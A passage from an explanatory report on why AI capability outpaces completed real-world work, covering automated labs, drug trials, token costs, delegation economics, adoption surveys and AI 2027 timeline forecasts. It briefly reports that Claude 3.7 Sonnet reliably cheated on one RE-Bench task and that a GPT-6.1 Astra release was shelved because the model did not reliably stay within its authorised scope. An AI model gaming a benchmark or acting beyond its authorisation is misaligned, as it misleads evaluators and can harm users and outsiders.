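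The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. It is better evidence that a model can score well on benchmarks without enabling most beginners to do the physical work. Leading models were already outperforming experts on written biology tests, yet few of the beginners who used them could complete the work by hand. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

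### GPT-5 and a robotic laboratory

Robots can do some of the skilled manual work. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks that connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round.

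Over six rounds in six months, the system tested about 36,000 mixtures. The best one produced a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published recipe's $698, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. The table, based on Smith, Wong and colleagues' *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, shows who did what.

| Work | Done by |
|---|---|
| Choosing mixtures, analysing results, proposing the next round | GPT-5 |
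| Rejecting designs that the robots couldn't carry out | A validation program |
| Combining the ingredients and measuring the protein | Robots |
| Writing the robots' protocols | Ginkgo staff |
| Preparing, loading and unloading materials | Ginkgo staff |
| Obtaining new ingredients, improving the DNA and cell extract | People on the project |

GPT-5 wasted little of the robots' time. Only two of the 480 plates in the main rounds had a fundamental design fault, partly because the validation program had already rejected many bad designs.

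It is harder to say how much of the saving was due to GPT-5. Cost and yield improved sharply in the fourth round, when the model first had web access, data-analysis tools and the paper with the best published recipe. But people had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract, and the project had no comparison that could separate the effects of these changes.

People's choices also seem to have affected the cost. The published recipe made 2.4 grams of protein per litre at a cost of $1,676. The new one made 3.04 grams per litre for about $1,283, so the cheaper mixture and the higher yield each account for roughly half of the saving per gram. At least 60% of the saving per litre came from using less cell extract and DNA, and the standard set-up fixed the amounts of both. GPT-5 chose the other ingredients, which may have kept the yield high despite the smaller amounts of extract and DNA.

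The result covers one protein and one production system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, they detected nine, but only six in large amounts. OpenAI acknowledges that the work needed experienced people to improve the protocols and handle the materials.

Other automated laboratories have had similar gaps. AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that the instructions loaded reliably for four of five test experiments, but the robot could fully execute only two. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents in digital and physical settings, notes that some laboratories have well-connected instruments with a narrow range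 of movements, while others have dexterous robots that are hard to connect to an agent.

Robots can also repeat one mistake hundreds of times. In autumn 2026, Google and the chemistry company Molecule.one used Gemini 4 Argon and a specialised system called Maria to look for a new chemical reaction. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that the first batch of 384 experiments failed to produce the expected reaction. Chemists found that nearly all contained the same two incompatible ingredients, a problem missed by both the AI systems and the chemists who adjusted the plan. One experiment without the problem ingredient had worked, and the next batch succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts.

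The project took about a month, so the failed batch wasted little time. If each round had taken a year, as a medical trial might, the same mistake would have wasted far more. A small pilot batch would probably have exposed the mistake before the robots ran the other experiments.

### Drug trials and the returns to intelligence

Cells can take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and studies in people often take years. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei compares such limits to an air force with no spare planes, where hiring more pilots achieves little. He proposes measuring the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a project gains from more intelligence when everything else stays the same.

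Amodei lists five things that can keep these returns low. Events in the outside world happen only so fast. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are too few measurements to choose between the many theories. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and people's habits restrict some actions, and the laws of physics make others impossible.

He nevertheless guesses that AI more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running as millions of copies, could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He argues that a small number of discoveries, such as gene editing, drive much of the field's progress, and that scientists could have made many of them years earlier. But he is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

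To illustrate how much drug development depends on trials, suppose a drug takes four years of discovery and laboratory work, then eight years of trials and review. Suppose also that one candidate in ten succeeds, and that the rest fail after an average of four years in trials. These are round numbers, not industry averages.

| Change | Years for one successful drug | Average years to a success, testing one candidate at a time | Candidates needed at once for a 90% chance of a success |
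|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84 | 22 |
| Instant discovery | 8 | 44 | 22 |
| Instant discovery, 20% succeed | 8 | 24 | 11 |
| Instant discovery, 50% succeed | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Instant discovery, 50% succeed, trials take half as long | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Instant discovery would remove only a third of the time a successful drug takes to develop, as Amdahl's law implies. A higher success rate helps a small company far more, because it can't afford to test many candidates at once. A large company that already tests 22 candidates in parallel would save most of the money it spends on failures, but its first successful drug would still take eight years unless the trials became shorter.

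Amodei thinks they can. He blames bureaucracy for some of the delay, but says much of it comes from drugs that barely work, whose small benefits take a large study to measure. The standard formula for the size of a trial supports him. With a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial that compares two averages needs about

n = 16σ² / δ²

patients in each group. Here δ is the difference the drug makes and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome among patients. If δ is a fifth of σ, each group needs 400 patients. A drug with twice the effect needs only 100.

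Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. He considers even that slower than necessary, but thinks about a year in total per drug is compatible with rapid progress. He expects AI to help scientists build cell and animal models, or even simulations, that better predict what will happen in people. Companies could then drop bad candidates before testing them on patients, and some drugs would need fewer rounds of trials.

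But a smaller trial can take just as long as a larger one. Recruiting 100 patients takes less time than recruiting 400, but if the benefit or a side effect takes three years to appear, both trials have to run for three years. A vaccine trial in a pandemic can finish early because many people soon catch the disease, whereas a treatment for ageing could take decades to judge. Amodei suggests that researchers may most need reliable biological markers of ageing, so that they can judge a treatment sooner.

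Better predictions face a similar delay at first, because researchers have to check them against patient outcomes. Old trials can provide some of that evidence, but their results may already be in an AI model's training data. A convincing test would use trials that are still running, and researchers would have to wait for those to finish. Once a simulation had passed such tests, it could save time on many later drugs. Better prediction is therefore likely to shorten drug development gradually, and most of all for drugs whose effects are large and appear early.

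### A data centre waiting for power

AI depends on things that take a long time to build. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Over five years, about nine tenths of the spending would go on building and equipping it.

A finished data centre design still needs a permit, a grid connection and chips, including memory chips. Suppose the permit takes 12 months and construction another 20, while the grid connection takes 36 months and the chips 18. If the developer orders the connection and the chips on the first day, the data centre can open after 36 months. If an AI agent prepared the permit application perfectly and halved the wait for approval, the data centre would still open after 36 months, because the finished building would stand without power for ten months instead of four.

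Halving the wait for the grid connection would save only four months, because the permit and construction still take 32. To open much sooner, the developer would have to shorten both the grid wait and those 32 months. Agents may help by finding a site with spare grid capacity or by spotting early that a supplier will be late. Such planning can be worth more than a faster design, but it can't produce a transformer or a memory chip.

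Delays are also expensive. If the developer has already spent the $38 billion and expects five years of use from it, each idle month wastes about $630 million, which is more than halving the running costs would save in a whole year ($450 million). Developers can reduce the loss by buying the chips later, but then they risk having power and no chips.

### The price of a token and the cost of a finished task

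AI companies charge for computing by the token, but a client cares about the cost of a finished job, which can fall even as the price per token rises. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for a similar score. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates that the cost of reaching that score fell to about a third. Since the number of tokens fell by a factor of more than eight, the price per token must have nearly tripled.

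METR (2026) describes a measure of this kind of change, the minimum a user must spend for a model to reach a fixed score. If a model can't reach the score however much the user spends, this minimum has no finite value.

The cost of a completed project also includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking. If an attempt costs c, checking it costs v and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average cost of one accepted result is

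(c + v) / p.

Suppose an agent uses $10 of tokens on each attempt, a person spends $20 worth of time checking it, and half the attempts succeed. An accepted result costs $60 on average. If tokens become 40% cheaper, that cost falls to $52. If tokens still cost $10 but the success rate rises to 75%, the cost falls to $40. This calculation assumes that another attempt can succeed, so it doesn't apply to jobs that the agent always gets wrong. It also leaves out the tokens the agent uses while it waits, which made up most of the cost of publishing the iPhone app.

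Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly the cost of achieving a given benchmark score falls in *The Price of Progress*. They combined archived prices with the number of tokens each model used on tests of science, mathematics and programming from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost fell by a factor of five to ten a year among the models that offered the best value at the time, and much more slowly among all models. The programming result is the least certain because it is based on 21 prices for 19 models.

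During the same period, the cost of running the leading models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The newest models were often larger and used more tokens to reason. On the science test, roughly half of the progress coincided with higher spending. The cost of matching last year's performance can therefore fall sharply each year even though the best performance available may cost more.

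Ord raises the same concern about time horizons, that the cost of the longest tasks may well have risen exponentially. Over seven years, models grew about 4,000 times larger and produced about 100,000 times as many tokens per task, though efficiency gains offset some of this growth.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a slower price decline across the wider market. For models of equal measured ability, the list price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Companies hardly cut the prices of existing models. The decline came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price, and it stopped in the first seven months of 2026.

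Even the 40% depends on how Zhu measures ability. Six of the benchmarks that link older and newer models showed signs that some models may have seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models but reduced the annual decline to about 30%.

Zhu does not find a reliable decline in the cost per completed task. All twelve intervals for these estimates include zero. Zhu has also withdrawn a result reported in an earlier version of the paper. The main problem is that the source measured each model's token use only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to assume the same number for every earlier month.

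This doesn't refute the much faster declines that others report. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. That estimate follows the cheapest way to reach each level of performance, and only 14 of the 87 models it uses appear in Zhu's data on tasks. Gundlach and colleagues also followed the best-value models, while Zhu's index includes models that are poor value too. A client who often switches models may see prices fall at closer to the faster rate, but none of these estimates includes the cost of checking the work.

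A project can therefore be possible long before it is affordable. Epoch AI imagines an AI that can reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model, but at a cost of $50,000. If that cost fell five- to tenfold each year, the same job would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later.

### More ideas than computers can test

AI research needs computing to run experiments as well as agents. Suppose a team has enough computing to test 20 ideas a week, but its researchers think of only 10. Half of its computing capacity is idle, so more ideas would help. If agents raise the number of ideas to 100 a week, 80 go untested. Computing then limits the team, and more ideas would only add to the backlog.

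Choosing better ideas would still help. If 5% of ideas work, a team that picks at random finds one good idea a week. Picking well enough that 10% of the ideas it tests work would give it two a week on the same computers. But picking well takes research judgement, which OpenAI's researchers say their agents still lack. The robotic laboratory faced a similar limit. Smith and colleagues say that materials, not staff, account for most of the cost of automated experiments.

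Small pilot experiments can also raise the number of discoveries. Suppose a pilot on a small model uses 5% of the computing of a full test and passes 90% of the good ideas, but also 20% of the bad ones. If the team gives a full test only to ideas that pass, it can screen about 70 ideas a week and find about three good ones. The original ten ideas a week would then use only about a seventh of its computing, so the extra ideas from agents become useful. The gain disappears if small models are a poor guide to large ones, and the team can learn that only by running some full tests.

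## When do organisations let a capable system do the work?

A company with plenty of computing power and a capable agent may still give the work to a person. Delegating a job to the agent is worthwhile when the value of success exceeds the cost of running the agent, checking its work and repairing its mistakes, plus the expected loss from errors that nobody catches. If an employee already does the job well, the value of success is what the company saves on that employee's time.

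Let H be the cost of having a person do the job, c the agent's running cost, v the cost of checking and r the cost of repairing an error. The agent gets the job right with probability p, the check catches a share d of its errors, and each error that slips through costs L. The agent is cheaper than the person if

c + v + (1−p)(d·r + (1−d)·L) < H.

Suppose an insurer pays €20 for an employee to assess a small claim. An AI agent does it for €1 and gets 90% of claims right. A check catches 95% of the agent's errors, and an employee redoes those claims for €20 each. Each missed error costs €300 in wrong payments and complaints.

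| Agent's reliability | Checking | Average cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €18, rereading the whole file | €22.40 |
| 90% | €3, reading marked passages | €7.40 |
| 90% | none | €31.00 |
| 99% | €18, rereading the whole file | €19.34 |
| 99% | none | €4.00 |

With the expensive check, the insurer should reject the agent, and each claim would cost €21.40 even if the agent were free. If the agent marks the passages it relied on and the cost of checking drops to €3, the insurer should accept it, even though its error rate is the same. But if the quick check caught only half of the errors, the average cost would go back up to €20.

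A more reliable agent saves little money while the insurer still rereads every file. Most of the saving comes when the insurer stops checking, which is worthwhile once the agent gets more than 93.7% of claims right. To be 95% confident that the agent is above that threshold, the insurer would need to see 46 claims in a row without an error. If an uncaught error cost €30,000 instead of €300, the insurer would need to see about 4,700 in a row.

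The calculation assumes that employees make no mistakes. If they got 3% of claims wrong and nobody noticed, the true cost of a claim assessed by an employee would be €29, and the agent would be cheaper even with the expensive check. A company that never measures its staff's errors can therefore reject a system that would do better.

Checking an AI system's work takes time, but it doesn't always cancel the time saved. In an OpenAI survey of 251 scientists, about 45% said they had to spend time checking or correcting ChatGPT's answers, according to UA.News' *Over two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT for ideas*. Respondents still estimated that they finished research tasks nearly twice as fast. That estimate may be too high, because they were judging their own speed for the company that makes ChatGPT.

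Fixing AI output can take as much work as doing the whole job by hand. La Nación's *Nueva paradoja de la IA*, which draws on reporting by The Guardian, describes a graphic designer whose clients sent her faulty AI designs to fix. Some had so many errors that she had to redraw them from scratch. On the marketplace Freelancer.com, job advertisements with labels such as "AI error" rose 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760. The number of these advertisements could rise even if AI designs were improving, because more people are using AI to make a first version.

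### Who bears the costs

The formula adds up losses and gains that fall on different people. A manager who approves an agent's work may take the blame for an error, while most of the saving goes to the company. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed a brief citing court decisions that didn't exist. In 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Someone in LoDuca's position has good reason to check more than the formula indicates, or to refuse to use the agent.

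The company is also liable to its customers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline had argued that it wasn't responsible for the information its chatbot gave. The potter could face a similar claim if her agent gave a customer the wrong returns period.

Employees may have to supply their unwritten knowledge to an AI system without sharing in the gains. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant trained on past conversations. On average, workers resolved 15% more issues per hour. Less experienced workers gained most, probably because the assistant passed on the best workers' methods. The best workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work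 fell a little. Employers may therefore have to pay experts to explain how they work.

A supplier that charges by the token earns money even when the tokens achieve nothing, so it has little financial reason to prevent waste such as the constant checking for Apple's decision in Kapoor and colleagues' app-publishing trial. When customers pay by result, the supplier may still be paid for failures that are counted as successes. In 2023, the software company Intercom began charging $0.99 for each customer question that its agent, Fin, resolved. Intercom also counted a question as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help, and some of those customers may have given up.

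In some fields, a regulator or professional body must approve the system first. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed a system called IDx-DR to screen people with diabetes for eye disease without a clinician reading the images. The evidence was a trial of 900 patients at ten clinics. The manufacturer also accepted liability for the system's errors, which removed one reason for doctors to refuse it. Regulators have reason to be cautious, because the public is more likely to blame them for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one.

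Developers also have to decide whether to release a system. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. OpenAI launched a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after the report. In the insurer's calculation, a mistake affects only the claim in question. An agent that takes unauthorised actions can do damage far out of proportion to the job, and outsiders may bear much of it.

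### Why safety-critical uses spread slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect such obstacles to slow AI's effect on the economy. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates several stages in the spread of a technology. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns these methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider growth in use, which may require changes to firms, social norms and laws.

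Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, gives an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses the model is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. Each stage can stall even when the one before it advances quickly. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, adds that testing a model doesn't show whether the products built on it are useful.

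According to Prospect, the two researchers think AI will take decades to transform most fields. One reason they give is safety. They point out that hospital systems for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often fail in real use. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested one such system, from the medical records company Epic, on patients at a Michigan hospital. It missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, yet raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Doctors would have had to examine eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. Epic's system was an older statistical model, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what AI could do in 2026, but a hospital would still have to test a newer system on its own patients.

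Rare situations also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the long development of self-driving cars as an example. The insurer could collect 4,700 test cases from old files in an afternoon, but a car company can't do the same for accidents that happen once in millions of miles. Simulations cover only the situations somebody thought to include.

### Could competition speed this up?

Some critics accept these obstacles but dispute the slow timetable. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens agrees that benchmarks can miss real-world usefulness and that safety-critical uses spread slowly, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact.

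Competition is one reason to expect faster change. If a rival insurer assesses a claim for €7.40 instead of €20, it can cut its premiums, and other insurers can't wait decades to respond. A new company can also design its procedures around agents from the start and so avoid the slow work of changing an old organisation.

General-purpose agents may shorten the product stage as well. An agent that can operate a company's existing software doesn't need a special product for every task, and it can write some of the software it lacks. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because coding agents could build it in-house.

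Agents might hire people for work they can't do. Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, reports that clients' agents have begun posting jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, with little success so far. Its chief executive, Hayden Brown, expects demand from agents to grow, though her company would earn fees from it.

These arguments are strongest for work that a company is allowed to delegate at its own risk. Competition has pushed software companies to adopt coding agents quickly, but a hospital can't win patients by using a system that its regulator has not approved. General-purpose agents can help companies build a medical product faster without shortening its safety trial. Adoption may therefore take a few years in programming and much longer in medicine, even with the same underlying model.

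### The productivity J-curve

Even a company that is free to delegate often has to reorganise first. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* why this can make a useful technology look like a failure. Companies spend money and staff time on new procedures, training and better records, and their accounts treat most of this as a cost, although it has lasting value.

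Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells €10 million of services a year. It assigns ten of them to reorganise its work for a year, and sales fall to €9 million. Measured output per employee falls 10%, but the figures leave out the better way of working that the firm has also produced. The next year, everyone returns to their usual jobs and sales reach €12 million. Measured productivity rises by a third, although part of that gain comes from the earlier investment. On a chart, the dip and rise look roughly like a J.

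Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting the unrecorded investment that accompanied computer hardware and software would put US productivity 15.9% above the official figures at the end of 2017.

The up-front cost also affects whether to delegate. The insurer saves €12.60 per claim with the cheap check, so if reorganising the claims department costs €1 million, the insurer must process about 79,000 claims to break even. A manager who expects to leave next year would bear the disruption, while a successor would get credit for the gains.

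Early disappointment is weak evidence for the J-curve, however, because a technology with no benefits would also produce a dip. If the theory is right, companies that reorganised should later pull ahead of those that did not.

### What the adoption figures count

Surveys from 2026 suggest that AI use is spreading faster than financial gains. The table combines US Census Bureau figures for American firms with McKinsey's May–June survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries.

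| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI (Census) | about 18% (November) | 22% (July) |
| Respondents at firms with over $1 billion in revenue whose firm is scaling agents (McKinsey) | 27% | 40% |
| The same for smaller firms (McKinsey) | about 22% | 22% |
| Respondents who credit AI with any effect on earnings (McKinsey) | about 37% | 37% |

The Census Bureau has no AI product to sell, but its measure of AI use is so broad that a shop using a chatbot to write notices counts the same as a bank running thousands of agents. The person who fills in the form also may not know what AI tools their colleagues use.

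McKinsey's 40% includes companies that are scaling agents in only one part of the business. In any single business function, such as marketing or software engineering, no more than 12% of all respondents were doing so. The earnings question is about profit before interest and tax, and many respondents can only guess what that would have been without AI. Neither survey measures what share of jobs agents finish without help.

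In the McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but this didn't raise company profits. Review queues and other slow steps could explain the difference, and people may also overestimate their own gains. About one respondent in five said their organisation had limited its use of AI because of running costs.

Tinkoff and colleagues also offer some support for the J-curve. Among the 6% of respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of their company's earnings and called its value significant, nearly three quarters said their companies had fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. But the group has only 92 people, and a profitable company can more easily afford to reorganise. McKinsey also sells advice on reorganising, so it gains if readers conclude that they need to reorganise.

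Executives' forecasts have been less reliable than their reports of current use. In 2025, 32% of them expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% said it had, yet 39% expected cuts in the year ahead.

In another survey, of nearly 6,000 executives, most similarly reported little measurable impact from AI so far, according to the Stanford economist Nick Bloom, whom Upwork (2026) quotes in a press release. Bloom sits on Upwork's economic advisory council. Upwork also has a commercial interest in the release's argument that companies need skilled people to make AI useful, because it sells access to freelancers.

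### What clients still pay freelancers to do

Purchase records avoid some of the problems with surveys. In November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a study of Upwork job postings. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings than for others in the same kind of work and the same month, according to MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). Posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. AI-related hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days than other hourly contracts. The larger budgets therefore seem to reflect bigger jobs more than better pay.

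In July, Upwork announced that freelancers who did AI work earned 34% more per hour than those who didn't. Earnings and posted rates are different measures, but much of that gap is probably because AI work is concentrated in fields that already paid well.

Both companies benefit from evidence that AI creates work for people. Their comparison also misses jobs that clients never posted because an agent did them. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports on a separate study of 49,610 Upwork freelancers, which found that demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to AI. A freelancer's price also became a better predictor of who got hired, while education, work history and client ratings together became a worse one. Clients may care less about a freelancer's skill if AI can partly make up for a lack of it.

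Upwork's chief executive told investors that AI had reduced activity on contracts of $500 or less, according to IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026). The delegation calculation would predict this for many small jobs, because a client can, for example, judge a $200 logo at a glance and loses little if it is poor.

Postings for large jobs have fallen too. In *The Upwork market in Q2 2026*, Ovcharenko (2026) counted 14.2% fewer postings from April to June than in the previous quarter. Postings for fixed-price jobs above $5,000 fell by 18.8%, compared with 12.2% for those under $100. Ovcharenko's company, GigRadar, serves freelancers who look for work on Upwork. The counts don't show whether clients used agents, hired elsewhere, or cancelled their projects.

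## How can a forecaster get from a capability to a completed project?

Most forecasts start from a benchmark because benchmarks offer years of comparable scores, while records of completed projects cover only a few months. The forecaster then has to allow for everything the benchmark leaves out. The best-documented attempt is part of the research behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply.

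### Benchmarks and gaps

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", defined as an AI system that the company can run as 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The paper's "benchmarks and gaps" method first estimates when AI will reach the top of a benchmark, then adds time for each remaining difference between the benchmark and the real job.

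The benchmark was RE-Bench, METR's set of engineering tasks from AI research. People who worked on a task for eight hours had a median score of 0.66, and the best AI result was about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic set the target score at 1.5, roughly what the best person achieves on an average task. They left out two of the seven tasks, because models could pass one by luck and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on the other. An S-shaped curve fitted to the record scores reached 1.5 in 2026. They had to guess the curve's maximum, and changing it by 0.25 moved the date by about half a year.

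They expected the agents of that time to need a lot of supervision on real eight-hour tasks, but to sometimes finish tasks of several hours with almost no help. The table lists the gaps that would remain between such agents and a superhuman coder. Each entry gives a median and an 80% range, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The last column combines the estimates of two professional forecasters from FutureSearch.

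| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long coding projects, with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Programs of more than 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Vague instructions and no tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Several projects that have to work together | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
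| The specialised work of an AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| The required cost and speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The forecasters can add the months together because an AI that crosses one gap must still meet all the earlier requirements. The sums measure months of progress rather than calendar time, so if AI assistance doubled the pace, 42 months of progress would take 21 months.

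The largest disagreement is over vague instructions and missing tests, where the medians range from 3 to 18 months. Clients often give vague instructions, as the potter did when she asked for "nice product pages". The evidence for this gap was thin. Lifland and Jurkovic looked at how far RE-Bench scores fell when an agent could no longer keep the best of several attempts. They acknowledge that they had better data only for task length and for cost and speed.

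The simulations gave median dates for a superhuman coder of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. All three forecasts assume no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or the companies, and no major disruption to supply chains. A month later, Lifland revised the model and his median moved to 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2095.

### Gaps that nobody listed

In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast*, FutureSearch endorsed the method but put its median at November 2033 after allowing for factors outside the model. Other critics objected to the method. One objection, in the LessWrong discussion *Comments on AI 2027*, is that people are bad at judging what a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. A respondent agreed that people once made this mistake about chess but argued that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far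 from real programming than RE-Bench is.

The row for anything overlooked is meant to cover such surprises, but its size is a guess, and the estimates of 3 and 14.7 months differ by a factor of nearly five. The forecasters later accepted that their dates for RE-Bench fitted poorly with the trend in time horizons, and that the model might be better without the benchmark.

The list also covers only coding inside an AI company, so it leaves out obstacles such as a bank that wants a signature, a courier who doesn't reply or a kiln that is full. But the months for cost and speed would mostly not apply to the potter, because she doesn't need thousands of agents working at 30 times human speed. A forecaster who borrows the method has to write a new list for each kind of project.

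### Forecasts that start from real work

The AI Futures Project later chose milestones that depend on what a company would do. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an Automated Coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher on the team, moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

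The team's model still relied on METR's time horizons to estimate how much progress was needed to reach an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two large weaknesses of this approach. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon will be easier than the last, and the answer can change the forecast date enormously.

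In August 2026 they therefore added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is the ratio of engineers' speed with AI to their speed without it. Both reflect some of what benchmarks miss. An engineer who spends all afternoon repairing an agent's code gets little uplift, even if the model scores well on benchmarks. The forecast extrapolates uplift minus one, because an uplift of one means AI makes no difference.

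This moves much of the uncertainty into measuring today's uplift. Anthropic employees estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, while the trade that OpenAI's staff said they would accept implies about 1.7 times. Subtracting one from each leaves gains of 11 and 0.7, so a forecaster who used the Anthropic figure would start about four doublings ahead of one who used the OpenAI figure. The two figures come from different companies and answer different questions.

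### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's investigation at Anthropic led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to change their forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they estimate that AI assistance alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. This roughly follows from METR's results, since scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

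The team's most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. At that time, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The new estimate put events five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario reaches the same speed-up around April 2027, according to a reconstruction described in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

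The November update forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher. A company that had one would rather fire all its human researchers than keep a team of the world's best researchers without AI. The AI needs good judgement about which research to do, as well as fast coding. The table gives the dates from different methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The team's full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
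| Extending the trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own reports of their productivity | mid-2028 |

All the authors now think this milestone will probably come in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The condition that nobody slows development matters because OpenAI had already shelved one release that autumn over safety concerns.

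The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on recent data from Anthropic. The February date also moved later when the simulations had to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. According to 凤凰网, outsiders can check the 1.9 figure against a published curve, but for the 80% figure they mostly have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that Anthropic redacted. If AI caused only half of the extra progress, the speed-up would be 1.45 instead of 1.7.

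In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks that compute for experiments probably contributed to the acceleration, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out. Tadepalli also objects that an automated researcher might still lack the data to become good at other work, which matters more for projects outside AI research. METR studied how fast AI improves AI, and its report has no evidence on that further step. A forecast of the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 therefore doesn't imply that agents will run shops or manage building sites by then. Zvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless development slows.

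### How long is the delay?

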